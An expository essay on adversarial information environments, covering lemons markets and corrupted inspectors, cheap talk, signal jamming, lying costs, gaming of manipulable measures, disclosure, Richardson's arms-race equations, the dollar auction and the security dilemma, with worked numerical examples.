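# Escalation in Adversarial Information Environments and the Limits of Self-Assessment

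## What makes an information environment adversarial

An information environment is adversarial when some sources of information gain by misleading the people who rely on them, and adapt to how those people interpret them. A market with dishonest dealers can be adversarial, as can a war in which each army feeds false reports to the other's spies, or an inbox that spammers are trying to reach. The parties may be individuals, companies, states or AI systems.

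### The used-car market and its inspectors

George Akerlof worked out the simplest example, the used car market, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). An owner who has driven a car for a year has a fair idea whether it is good or a lemon, the American term for a bad car. A buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. That price is less than a good car is worth, so some owners of good cars decide to keep them. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars leave the market too.

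This can go on until nothing is for sale, as Akerlof shows with a small model. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, x, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality p/2, and a buyer values it at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is always less than p. At a price of 1, the average car is worth 0.75 to the buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the better cars are withdrawn and the average falls to about 0.56. No price works, so nobody trades. Akerlof says he chose the car market for its concreteness, but the model also shows a harm of dishonesty that is easy to miss, which is that it prevents honest sales as well as taking money from cheated buyers.

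Akerlof also lists institutions that keep real markets from emptying, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. The most obvious remedy is to have the car inspected. In *Paranoia: A Beginner's Guide*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka (2025) observes that if the inspection is honest, the problem costs the buyer about as much as the inspector's fee. He then imagines that the salesman also owns the inspection business and has just opened another business that certifies his inspectors as legitimate.

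The same trick can work against every remedy Akerlof lists, because each one requires the buyer to trust somebody who vouches for the car instead of the car itself. A guarantee, for example, is worthless unless the guarantor pays.

In game theory, the *sender* is the party that knows something and sends a message about it, and the *receiver* is the party that reads the message and acts on it. A child who says she has brushed her teeth is a sender, and the parent who decides whether to send her back to the bathroom is a receiver. *Private information* is what one party knows and the other does not, such as whether the child really brushed.

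### Noise, bias and adaptation

Suppose a buyer pays an inspector to estimate how many more miles a car will run. An honest inspector with bad light and only ten minutes will overestimate about as often as he underestimates. His reports are noisy, but the buyer can reduce the noise with more information of the same kind, by getting two or three more inspections and averaging the estimates.

Another inspector likes to please dealers, so he adds a fifth to every estimate of how long a car will last. Averaging more of his estimates doesn't help, because they are all inflated. But a buyer who compares his old reports with how long those cars lasted can measure the inflation and correct for it. A biased source is about as useful as an honest one if the receiver knows the bias and it stays constant.

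The dealer's own inspector is harder to correct for, because he wants the car sold and pays attention to what buyers do with his reports. If they start to discount his mileage figures, he can inflate the figures further, or he can report the mileage honestly and say nothing about the brakes. The buyers' correction worked for last year's reports, but the inspector has changed this year's reports in response to it.

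*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes data that drift over time from data that change in response to a spam filter. Ordinary email drifts as people change jobs or pick up new slang, and existing learning programs could already cope with that. They did not allow for spammers, who write the next message with the filter in mind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had earlier drawn a similar contrast, in a passage reproduced in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*, between a Manichaean devil of "refined malice", who bluffs, and an Augustinian devil, who is stupid. Noise and fixed bias are problems of the Augustinian kind, which may be difficult but which intelligence can beat.

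The receiver often can't tell from one wrong report which kind of source produced it. A car that dies at half the promised mileage is consistent with any of the inspectors above. The difference shows up over time, when the receiver changes how he reads the reports. Random errors continue as before and a fixed bias stays the same, but an adaptive source's errors move to wherever the receiver has stopped checking.

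Adaptation alone does not make a source an adversary, though. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) describes a software company that uses an automatic classifier to filter job applicants. Some applicants work out what the classifier rewards. One polishes her résumé, and another puts more energy into open-source projects. Both have adapted, but the second may well have become a better programmer by doing so, in which case the company is right to rate him higher.

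Some tactics also fall between improvement and fraud. *Strategic Classification* (2015) reserves the word "gaming" for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but still give someone an unintended advantage. Gaming can ruin a measure as thoroughly as lying can. The usual summary is Goodhart's law, which *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". So even if no one lies, an environment is adversarial for the receiver when senders benefit from the receiver being mistaken and adjust their behavior to keep the receiver mistaken.

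### What a certificate is worth

The *likelihood ratio* gives an exact measure of the harm that the dealer's inspector does. It is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A wet pavement is good evidence of rain because it is much more probable if it has rained than if it has not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way, so it doesn't help to decide whether the claim is true.

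Suppose an independent inspector checks 100 used cars, 50 good and 50 lemons, and certifies 90 per cent of the good cars and 10 per cent of the lemons. His certificate has a likelihood ratio of 9. He certifies 45 good cars and 5 lemons, so a buyer who sees a certificate can be 90 per cent sure that the car is good. Then the dealer buys the inspection firm, and the inspector starts certifying 90 per cent of the lemons as well, so he certifies 45 good cars and 45 lemons. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the buyer can be only 50 per cent sure that a certified car is good, the same as before seeing the certificate.

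What the buyer believes depends on whether he has heard about the sale of the firm. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. A buyer who has not heard about the sale still treats the certificate as nine times more likely on a good car than on a bad one. He still feels 90 per cent sure, but he is now right only half the time. His calculation is the same as before and contains no mistake, so he will not find one by checking it.

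The buyer might sensibly ask whether the inspector is any good. The dealer opened his certification business to answer that question. If the business certifies the dealer's inspector no matter what he does, its seal has a likelihood ratio of 1 as well, and a rating agency for certifiers would only raise the same question about the agency. An *outside check* would help, meaning a test of the buyer's judgement whose result does not depend on that judgement. A year of driving the car is one, though an expensive one. A mechanic with no connection to the dealer would come close, provided the buyer can find one without the dealer's help.

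Akerlof's buyers know what share of the cars are lemons, and they lower their offers to match. Nobody fools them and their calibration is fine, but they lose trades that would have made both sides better off. The buyer with the worthless certificate does trade, but on a false belief. A commenter under Habryka's essay made a similar point, objecting that the lemons market is too simple an example because the buyer at least knows which fact the seller is hiding. Habryka agreed with almost all of the commenter's point, and thought that the harder cases could be modelled as a more intelligent adversary with a very large number of openings to attack. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because a dealer has far more ways to deceive a buyer who has not yet considered that a dealer might own the inspector.

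### Two questions

Why do tactics in adversarial information environments grow harsher, and why do the people in them so badly misjudge themselves and the ideas they reason with?

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, drivers in Britain keep to the left, and nobody there would gain by being the only one on the right. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Akerlof's empty market is an equilibrium because an owner who turned up alone with a good car would get no offer worth taking. The concept is also limited as a guide to behaviour because, as Dalvi and colleagues point out, an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, and standard game theory gives no guidance when the opponent does not.

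*Escalation* is a sequence in which each side's move gives the other a reason to make a more expensive or more aggressive one. Diners at two tables in a small restaurant escalate when each group talks louder to hear itself over the other, though nobody wants a noisy evening. In the car market, buyers ask for a certificate, so the dishonest dealer acquires an inspector. Buyers then want proof that the inspector is legitimate, so the dealer opens a certification business. Each step is a reasonable reply to the one before it, given that the dealer wants to cheat buyers, and the cost of selling a used car keeps going up.

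People judge information through a *framework*, the set of concepts, assumptions and standards of evidence they use to interpret what they observe. Seeing the same low price, one buyer thinks the owner must be in a hurry, while another suspects rust. As Habryka says of such markets, a low offer is evidence both of a bargain and that the seller knows something. How much weight each reading gets depends on the buyer's framework. Suspicion doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the second buyer also takes a clean inspection report as a sign of bribery, no report can correct him.

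Habryka's essay *Diagonalization* (2025) breaks an adaptive adversary's attack into steps. The adversary gathers information about how the target makes decisions and uses it to build a model of the target. He then uses the model to predict how the target will react to different inputs, and searches for inputs that reliably produce the reaction he wants.

A car dealer learns that a certain buyer will take any certified car priced close to the published guide, so he searches his lot for the worst car that meets that description and offers it. The buyer's rule may have worked well on a thousand ordinary cars, but that record is poor evidence about this one, because the dealer chose it precisely because the rule fails on it.

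The same trouble affects the buyer's *self-assessment*, his judgement of his own accuracy, conduct, abilities or framework. If he asks himself whether he is a good judge of cars, he will think of the bargains he remembers, the dealers he saw through and how sound this car seems. He is then testing his method by using that same method, which the dealer has studied. Accidental faults are often easy to notice, as when a bathroom scale shows a grown man's weight as nine kilos. An adversary has every reason to avoid such obvious errors, so the dealer will look for a way to mislead the buyer while leaving him confident that he is right.

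Self-assessment may still have value, and the adversary may not always win. Deception can defeat its own purpose, which limits how far anyone will take it. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not disguise an email so heavily that it no longer helps sell the product. Habryka thinks that nobody has a clear solution to a competent adversary, and he expects people to fall back on ignoring their sources, purging the untrustworthy or acting unpredictably. But he also calls the fit between his model and reality "pretty messy". The model contains only the adversary and the target, with no independent auditor, and in its extreme case the adversary predicts everything the target will do.

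In most real cases, the compromise is only partial. A critic in the discussion under *Paranoia* describes them as situations in which an adversary may have compromised some of a person's internal processes, especially when it is hard to identify which. Even partial compromise makes self-assessment difficult. A buyer who suspects that the dealer has learned one of his habits, but doesn't know which, has to look for it using habits that may include that one.

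## Why exaggeration persists when nobody is fooled

A dealer may keep exaggerating to buyers who know about his bias and can correct for it, even if he gains nothing by it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) calls it a fallacy to claim that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying". Whether the fallacy matters in a given case depends largely on what the sender must give up to exaggerate. The simplest case is the one in which he gives up nothing.

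### Costless messages

Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* when sending it costs the same whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard analysis. In its model, only the sender knows a single number, called the state, and the receiver takes an action that affects both sender and receiver.

Suppose a laboratory head tells a finance director what share of a fund her project needs. The need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The director wants to grant exactly what the project needs, and his loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the need. The head wants the grant to exceed the need by a bias, b, here 0.1, and her loss is the square of the difference between the grant and that higher amount. Both of them know this. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, calls this version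 of the model the workhorse of applied research.

Exact figures cannot remain credible in this setting. If the director believed them, a head whose project needs 0.3 would ask for 0.4. Once he learned to subtract 0.1, she would ask for 0.5. She can state a larger number as easily as a smaller one, so they never settle on a figure.

Vague messages can stay truthful. Suppose the head says only "small" or "large", and the director takes "small" to mean a need below 0.3 and "large" to mean a need above it. He does best by granting the middle of each range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A head whose project needs 0.2 would like 0.3. Of the two possible grants, 0.15 is closer, so she truthfully says "small". The cut has to fall at 0.3 because a head whose project needs exactly that much would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either grant.

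The same reasoning limits the number of messages. At every cut the sender must be indifferent between the grants on either side, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the two ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 long. Three ranges would not fit between 0 and 1, because the second would have to be longer than 0.4 and the third longer than 0.8. Once the bias reaches 1/4, even two ranges do not fit and the director learns nothing. (He can also learn nothing at a smaller bias, if he ignores every message and the head therefore has no reason to choose hers carefully.) Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria take this form under much wider assumptions about preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and replaced the proof, but the theorem still holds.

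Vagueness hurts both players. The director's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he had no message at all. The head's average loss is 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if she could commit to telling the truth. The director would do better to hand her the fund, since she would then overspend by 0.1 every time and his loss would be 0.010. As Kartik recounts, Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that in this example the director should delegate whenever the head's bias is small enough for her messages to carry any information.

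There is no deception in this model, but there is no exaggeration in the ordinary sense either, because "small" and "large" mean whatever the two players take them to mean. They could swap the words without changing anything. To produce exaggeration, a model needs claims with a literal meaning and something that makes the sender stop at one claim instead of going on to the next.

### Signal jamming

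In *signal jamming*, a sender distorts a signal at some loss. The receiver expects the distortion and discounts it, so nobody is fooled, but the sender would do worse by stopping. Stein took the method from earlier work, including a 1982 paper by Bengt Holmström about managers whose employers judge them by their results.

In a simplified model, a company's reported profit is the sum of its true strength, luck, and any distortion, a, that the manager adds at a cost to himself of a²/2. Investors put a weight k on the report, so each extra unit of reported profit raises their estimate of the company's strength by k. If the variance of strength is three times the variance of luck, then k = 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The stakes, S, are what the manager gains when the estimate rises by one unit. The next unit of distortion brings him Sk and costs him a, so he adds distortion until a = Sk.

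At S = 1 the distortion is 0.75 and costs him 0.28. Investors can calculate the distortion too, so they subtract 0.75 from the report and judge the company as accurately as if he had added nothing. At S = 3 the distortion is 2.25 and costs 2.53. Tripling the stakes makes the waste nine times as large, and investors still believe what they would have believed without the distortion.

A manager who stops exaggerating on his own does worse still. Investors cannot see that he has stopped, so they keep subtracting the exaggeration they expect. In this model he always loses twice what he saves. At S = 1 he saves 0.28, but their estimate drops by 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, and he loses 0.56. At S = 3 he saves 2.53 and loses 5.06.

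Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. The manager would be better off, and investors no worse off, if he reported honestly and they believed him. But once investors trusted him, he could gain 0.28 at S = 1 by distorting again, so the trust would not last.

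The discounting does not set off a runaway race, though. Investors subtract a fixed amount, which leaves the value of the next unit of distortion where it was, so the manager has no reason to go beyond Sk. He distorts more only if the stakes rise or investors put more weight on the report. (Arms-race equations differ on this point, because in them each side's effort depends directly on the other's.)

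In Stein's full model the distortion is a kind of borrowing. Managers raise this year's earnings by cutting investments that outsiders cannot see, such as extra staff time for looking after clients, and the company earns less next year as a result. Let π be the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at the current price, α the weight that investors put on the latest earnings, and r the discount rate. The return that a hidden investment must promise before managers will make it is then

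(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r) − 1.

If managers sell no shares, the required return equals r. If r is 10 per cent, α is 0.2, and managers expect to sell 5 per cent of their shares, the required return rises to about 27 per cent. Managers then turn down hidden investments that would have returned 15 or 20 per cent.

The evidence on this is hard to interpret, because the investments that managers sacrifice are the ones that don't show up clearly in the accounts. The economist Michael Jensen observed that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, and inferred that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replies that managers who demand a 27 per cent return will announce only very good projects, so prices would rise even if managers were holding back. That seems right, but it shows only that Jensen's evidence doesn't settle the matter.

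Stein's evidence includes a case study of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that financed small technology firms whose losses did not appear in its income statement. A change in accounting standards in 1985 made those losses appear. Analog's yearly investment in the firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. Stein calls the case suggestive, and a single company can't support a much stronger conclusion.

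Cutting investment can also convey information. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2026), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, model managers who privately know whether a blow to their company's value will last. Those who know it is temporary cut investment to raise earnings, which shows investors that the company is sound. Firms with strong fundamentals don't need to do this. Stein's managers know no more about their company's lasting strength than investors do, so their distortion conveys nothing and its cost is wasted.

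In all of these models, one side influences the signal and the other reads it. When several players do both, each must form beliefs about what the others believe, including what they believe about everyone else's beliefs. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) solves a class of such games exactly and quantifies the marginal value of shifting an opponent's beliefs.

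### Lying costs and credulous receivers

The laboratory head could send any message without penalty. In practice, a false claim usually carries some penalty. An auditor may catch it, falsifying the numbers takes time, and many people dislike lying even when they would get away with it. Kartik adds such a penalty to the cheap-talk model and finds that senders exaggerate almost all the time.

Suppose the head now incurs a penalty equal to the square of the gap between what she asks for and what her project needs. A head whose project needs 0.5 will ask for almost exactly 0.6, and the director, who expects the exaggeration, will grant 0.5. If she asked honestly for 0.5, he would assume she needed 0.4. Asking for more than 0.6 would get her a larger grant, but the extra penalty would cancel the gain. Over most of the scale, the exaggeration is close to the bias divided by the weight of the penalty,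 so doubling that weight would roughly halve the exaggeration.

This breaks down near the top because nobody can ask for more than the whole fund. A head whose project needs 0.95 cannot exaggerate by 0.1. With these numbers, Kartik's equations imply that everyone who needs more than about 0.86 asks for the whole fund. The director cannot tell them apart, so she grants each 0.93. Kartik proves that a heavier penalty shrinks this group but never eliminates it. As the penalty approaches zero, almost everyone makes the highest claim.

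The penalty reduces the director's average loss from 0.031 to about 0.0002. More surprisingly, it also reduces the head's average loss, from 0.041 to about 0.019 even counting her penalties, because the director now has a reason to take her figures seriously.

So far every receiver has seen through the exaggeration. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) considers an audience in which some people believe whatever they hear. For example, a stock analyst might want investors to value a share, on average, at $1 more than it is worth. If one investor in five is credulous, the analyst overstates the value by $5. The other four subtract the $5, the credulous one overvalues the share by $5, and the average valuation is $1 too high. In general, the analyst inflates the claim by b/q, where b is the average overvaluation the analyst wants and q is the fraction of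 the audience that is credulous.

Teaching investors to be sceptical therefore makes things worse for those who don't learn. If only one in twenty is credulous, the analyst overstates the value by $20. The average error is still $1 per investor, but a quarter as many people are now deceived, each by four times as much. Kartik and colleagues see this kind of deception as a possible argument for forcing banks to separate their research from their investment banking, since sophisticated investors can decode the analyst's claims with or without the rule.

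The b/q result holds only if the scale has no upper limit and the analyst cares only about the average response. If the scale has an upper limit, credulous receivers affect the sender much as a lying penalty does, and the highest claims bunch together again. Exaggeration can also persist without any credulous receivers. Kartik and colleagues note that when there is a single receiver, the sender only has to think, perhaps wrongly, that she might be naive.

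### Unequal skill at gaming a measure

In the signal-jamming example, investors could subtract 0.75 because they knew that the manager would add 0.75. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what happens when senders differ in how well they can distort a signal. Each sender has a natural action, which is what he would do if nobody were judging him, and a gaming ability. The signal that the receiver sees is

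natural action + stakes × weight × gaming ability.

Each person's distortion is the earlier distortion, Sk, multiplied by a number that varies from person to person. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the receiver could subtract the same amount from every signal and lose no information. When gaming ability varies, a college that sees a high exam score cannot tell whether the student is well prepared in general or has an expensive tutor.

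Suppose natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and the stakes are 1. A college that has never used the scores finds that they match students' natural preparation exactly, so it gives them a weight of 1. Students respond with test preparation, and the college finds that the best weight is now 0.5. At 0.5 students prepare less, and the best weight rises to 0.8. The adjustments settle at 0.68, where the weight is the best response to the behaviour it produces. The scores then leave 32 per cent of the variation in natural preparation unexplained. If the stakes triple, the same formulas give a weight of 0.40 and an unexplained share of 60 per cent. Raising the stakes in the signal-jamming example wasted effort but left the receiver's beliefs intact, whereas here it also destroys information.

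A college that could commit itself in advance would give scores a weight of 0.59, below the 0.68 at which the adjustments settle. Students prepare less at the lower weight, so their scores are more informative, and the college's average error falls by about a tenth. The college would seem to be ignoring useful data, because scores this informative would justify a weight of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes such restraint difficult. One college among many has little effect on how students prepare, so underusing the scores only puts it at a disadvantage.

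Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) shows that when new observers can see people's actions, existing observers can end up with worse information. If landlords start to consult credit scores, for instance, borrowers have more reason to inflate them, and banks may learn less from them.

All of this assumes that the receiver cares only about the natural action. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* notes that a college might also value the ability to study for a test, and that the main result can reverse if it values that ability enough. A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that this could happen in practice. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, compares similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider on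 the entrance exam, which fits the idea that wealthy families pay for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted college outcomes better. Higher stakes therefore both increased gaming and made the measure more informative, though about a somewhat different quantity from the one in the basic model.

### Disclosure and rival senders

Results are much more hopeful when senders may keep quiet but cannot lie, a case that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed in separate papers of 1981. Suppose every car owner has an honest inspection report scoring the car from 0 to 1 and can either show it or say nothing. If buyers treated a silent owner's car as average, at 0.5, every owner with a better score would show the report. The silent cars would then average 0.25, so owners with scores above 0.25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain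 by speaking. Economists call the process *unravelling*. It resembles the collapse of Akerlof's market, except that the owners of good cars leave the silent group rather than the market.

For unravelling to be complete, buyers must know that every owner has a report, and must assume the worst when an owner doesn't show it. Showing the report must also be free. If it costs 0.1, owners with scores below 0.2 keep their reports to themselves, because buyers value a car without a report at 0.1 and showing one would raise the price by less than it costs. If some owners have never had an inspection, buyers can't infer much from a missing report, and the owner of a bad car can pass as one of them.

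Kartik shows that cheap talk and disclosure are opposite ends of a single scale, the cost of lying. He considers senders who can withhold information freely and always want the receiver to think as highly of them as possible. When lying costs almost nothing, they all make the highest claim and the receiver learns nothing. As the cost of lying grows without limit, their claims approach the truth and the receiver learns everything.

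Competition between senders can sometimes substitute for a receiver's scepticism. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that interested parties who cannot lie may reveal the whole truth even to a naive receiver, provided that for each relevant fact, someone who can prove it gains by revealing it. For example, a car buyer who doesn't think to ask about the brakes may still hear about them from a rival dealer. In 2017, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica studied persuaders who choose what evidence to produce, and found that competition does not always increase the information revealed. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce that information only if each persuader, acting alone, could supply any more informative body of evidence than the one already available.

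The cost of reporting limits these results too. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, competing parties pay to disclose facts and weigh the cost against their influence on the decision. They typically never reveal everything, and the decision-maker may do better by barring one of them from reporting.

A few facts about a real market therefore determine which group of results applies to it. Honest disclosure is likely where receivers can easily verify a claim and know that the sender has the evidence, or where a rival has the same evidence and profits from publishing it. Exaggeration is likely where distorting a claim is costly but possible and no rival can prove the claim false. If senders also differ in their skill at distortion, even a receiver who understands the game perfectly will lose information. A dealer may face both situations with the same car, because the inspector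 has a record of last year's mileage but the remaining life of the gearbox is a matter of opinion.

Unravelling, in which buyers assume the worst of any seller who withholds a report, depends on a report that nobody can fake. A dealer who understands this has a reason to corrupt the inspection instead of changing his own claims. Once he owns the inspection firm, its certificates become cheap talk, meaning statements the buyer can't verify. Because he always wants the highest price he can get, his bias is too large for the buyer to learn anything from them.

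## How each side's reaction drives the other's

Signal jamming is wasteful, but the distortion does not grow by itself. It can grow when rivals respond to each other's efforts. If one car dealer doubles his advertising, the dealer across the road has a reason to spend more, which gives the first dealer a reason to spend more still. Whether their spending levels off or rises until one is bankrupt depends on how strongly each responds to the other.

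### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for two countries, A and B, as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here x is the level of A's arms, y is the level of B's, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so a large k means A reacts strongly. The term ax is the fatigue and expense of keeping up A's own arms, which slows further growth. The last term, g, is A's grievance against B, which is negative if A is content. B's equation has the same three parts, with h as B's grievance. If both countries scrapped all their weapons at once, x and y would be zero but the rates of change would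 be g and h, so two countries with grievances would start arming again.

Suppose that B adds one unit of arms and keeps it. A responds by adding k/a units, at which point its extra expense balances its extra alarm. B then adds l/b units for each of those, or kl/(ab) units in all. If ab is greater than kl, each exchange is smaller than the last and the race settles, but if ab is less than kl, each exchange is larger.

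Countries don't really take turns, but the calculus gives the same condition. Let X be the distance of A's arms from the level at which neither side would change anything. The grievances then drop out, and the two equations combine into

X″ + (a + b)X′ + (ab − kl)X = 0.

Its solutions grow or shrink as e^(rt), where r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0. The two values of r are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. When ab exceeds kl, both are negative, so any disturbance dies away. When kl exceeds ab, one is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially.

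In a stable race, A's arms settle at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, that level is 1.5/0.75, or 2. With these values as yearly rates, two countries that start unarmed would each reach 0.8 after one year and 1.7 after four, and would never pass 2. If k and l are 2 instead, they would each reach 1.7 after one year, 6.4 after two and 54 after four. The formula then gives −1, and both countries move away from that level.

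Grievances affect where a stable race settles, but not whether it is stable. Even two contented countries can escalate without limit if they react strongly enough to each other. With k = l = 2 and g = h = −1, they would disarm if both started below 1, but if both started at 1.1, they would reach 3 in three years. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is really defensiveness.

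If A responded to the gap between B's arms and its own, rather than to the size of B's arsenal, every arms race would settle, because A's build-up would close the gap that alarmed it. Richardson thought this kind of rivalry had some effect, but he rejected it as a full explanation because arms races do occur.

Richardson tried his equations on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances were alike, so that k = l and a = b. The yearly increase in total spending, plotted against the total, should then lie on a straight line with a slope of k − a. His four points lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73, which would make this a runaway race.

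Four points are not many, and other explanations fit them too. Smith points out that spending would also grow exponentially if the two countries ignored each other and each had an arms industry that lobbied for bigger budgets, or if both were responding to a third country. Later researchers have fitted the equations to many pairs of countries, and most surveys of their work find only limited evidence of stable reactions. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

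The model is more useful for thinking about escalation than for forecasting it. Smith notes that x and y could stand for hostility instead of weapons. He also notes that three countries can be unstable even when every pair is stable. For example, if each country's fatigue is 1 and its reaction to each rival is 0.6, a single exchange between two countries shrinks to 0.36 of its size. With three countries, each has a combined reaction of 1.2, which is more than its fatigue can offset. Delay can also be destabilising, since each side replies to a threat that has already changed. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that the equilibrium becomes unstable once decisions take longer than a critical time.

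In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, a note in *Nature*, Richardson (1951) left out the names of the opposing nations because their motives are "supposed to be common to mankind". But he also said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", although people who do stop to think can escalate too.

### Paying to stay in

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar.

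Suppose Ann bids 10 cents, hoping to make 90. Ben bids 20 cents, Ann bids 30, and they continue in steps of 10. Once Ben bids 60 cents over Ann's 50, the auctioneer is sure of a profit. When Ben bids a dollar, Ann is at 90 cents. She loses 90 cents if she stops but only 10 if she bids $1.10 and wins, so she bids. Now Ben loses a dollar if he stops but only 20 cents if he bids $1.20 and wins, so he bids too. For either of them, another raise costs 20 cents more than they are already committed to pay and might win a dollar, and this is still true when the bidding reaches $5.

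Shubik reported that it was not unusual for the two bidders to pay between three and five dollars in total, though his evidence came from informal play, including at parties. The psychologist Allan Teger later ran the auction as an experiment and found that people who had started bidding to make money talked more and more about beating the other bidder or not looking foolish. Someone who wants to win for its own sake has a reason to keep bidding that the arithmetic above leaves out.

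The auction need not escalate if the bidders know each other's limits. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist, solved it in 1986 for bidders with equal budgets. If each has $2.50 and bids go up in steps of 5 cents, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should give up. Someone who has bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 for another 95 cents and be certain of the dollar, so a bid of $1.55 wins because a rival who has bid less should not challenge it. By the same reasoning, someone at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, so a bid of 60 cents wins as well. In a real auction, nobody knows the other bidder's budget, and few people reason backwards through three steps.

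The *war of attrition*, which the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced to study contests between animals, is a similar game in which the players choose only when to quit. Suppose two newspapers in a small town each lose $100 a day by selling below cost, and the survivor will gain $1,000 when the other closes. Each morning, each owner decides whether to continue. In the symmetric equilibrium, each closes with a probability of 1/11 on any given morning. An owner who stays has a 1 in 11 chance of gaining $1,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of losing $100. These cancel out, so he is indifferent between staying and closing. About 15 per cent of the time, both papers are still open after ten days, and each owner has lost as much as the prize is worth. Neither has made a mistake, because the money already lost doesn't affect the decision, which is the same on the eleventh morning as on the first.

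Real players may be more cautious than this. In a 2010 experiment, Hannah Hörisch and Oliver Kirchkamp found that people in wars of attrition gave up earlier than the theory predicts, although people in auctions where everyone pays a single sealed bid tended to bid too much. So a contest in which losers pay doesn't inevitably escalate out of control, and the dollar auction's reputation probably comes partly from its being played at parties.

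### Fear between peaceful countries

Two countries can escalate even when neither wants anything the other has. In the *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a householder putting bars on the windows, which need not alarm anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

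A *spiral* is escalation between parties who each see their own moves as defensive and the other's as hostile. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of Jervis's spiral model. Misperception makes it worse. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. A government doesn't see that its weapons frighten others, so it can't believe that others are arming out of fear. It reasons that its neighbours know it is peaceful, so only an aggressor would object to its army. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary.

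In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the *deterrence model*, in which one side is an aggressor watching for signs of weakness. The two models give opposite advice about the same build-up, because threats make things worse and concessions help if the other side is frightened, while concessions encourage an aggressor and a firm threat may stop it. Jervis's example of wrongly applying the spiral model to an aggressor is British policy in the 1930s. Many in Britain thought that misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, which Jervis says helped to destroy Europe.

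Whether a threat deters may also depend on what the other party can do next. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* argues that research on this has produced contradictory results partly because laboratory experiments often fix how much each person can hurt the other. Outside the laboratory, someone who is losing an argument can fetch a weapon, so a threat that would otherwise have silenced them may lead them to arm themselves.

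Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that spirals can occur even when neither side is biased. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its neighbour is greedy. A greedy neighbour would enlarge its army nine times in ten, and a peaceful but nervous one five times in ten. Out of 100 such neighbours, 27 greedy ones and 35 peaceful ones would enlarge their armies. A government that sees its neighbour do so should therefore raise its estimate from 30 to 44 per cent (27 out of 62). It then has more reason to arm, and if it does, the neighbour can make the same calculation.

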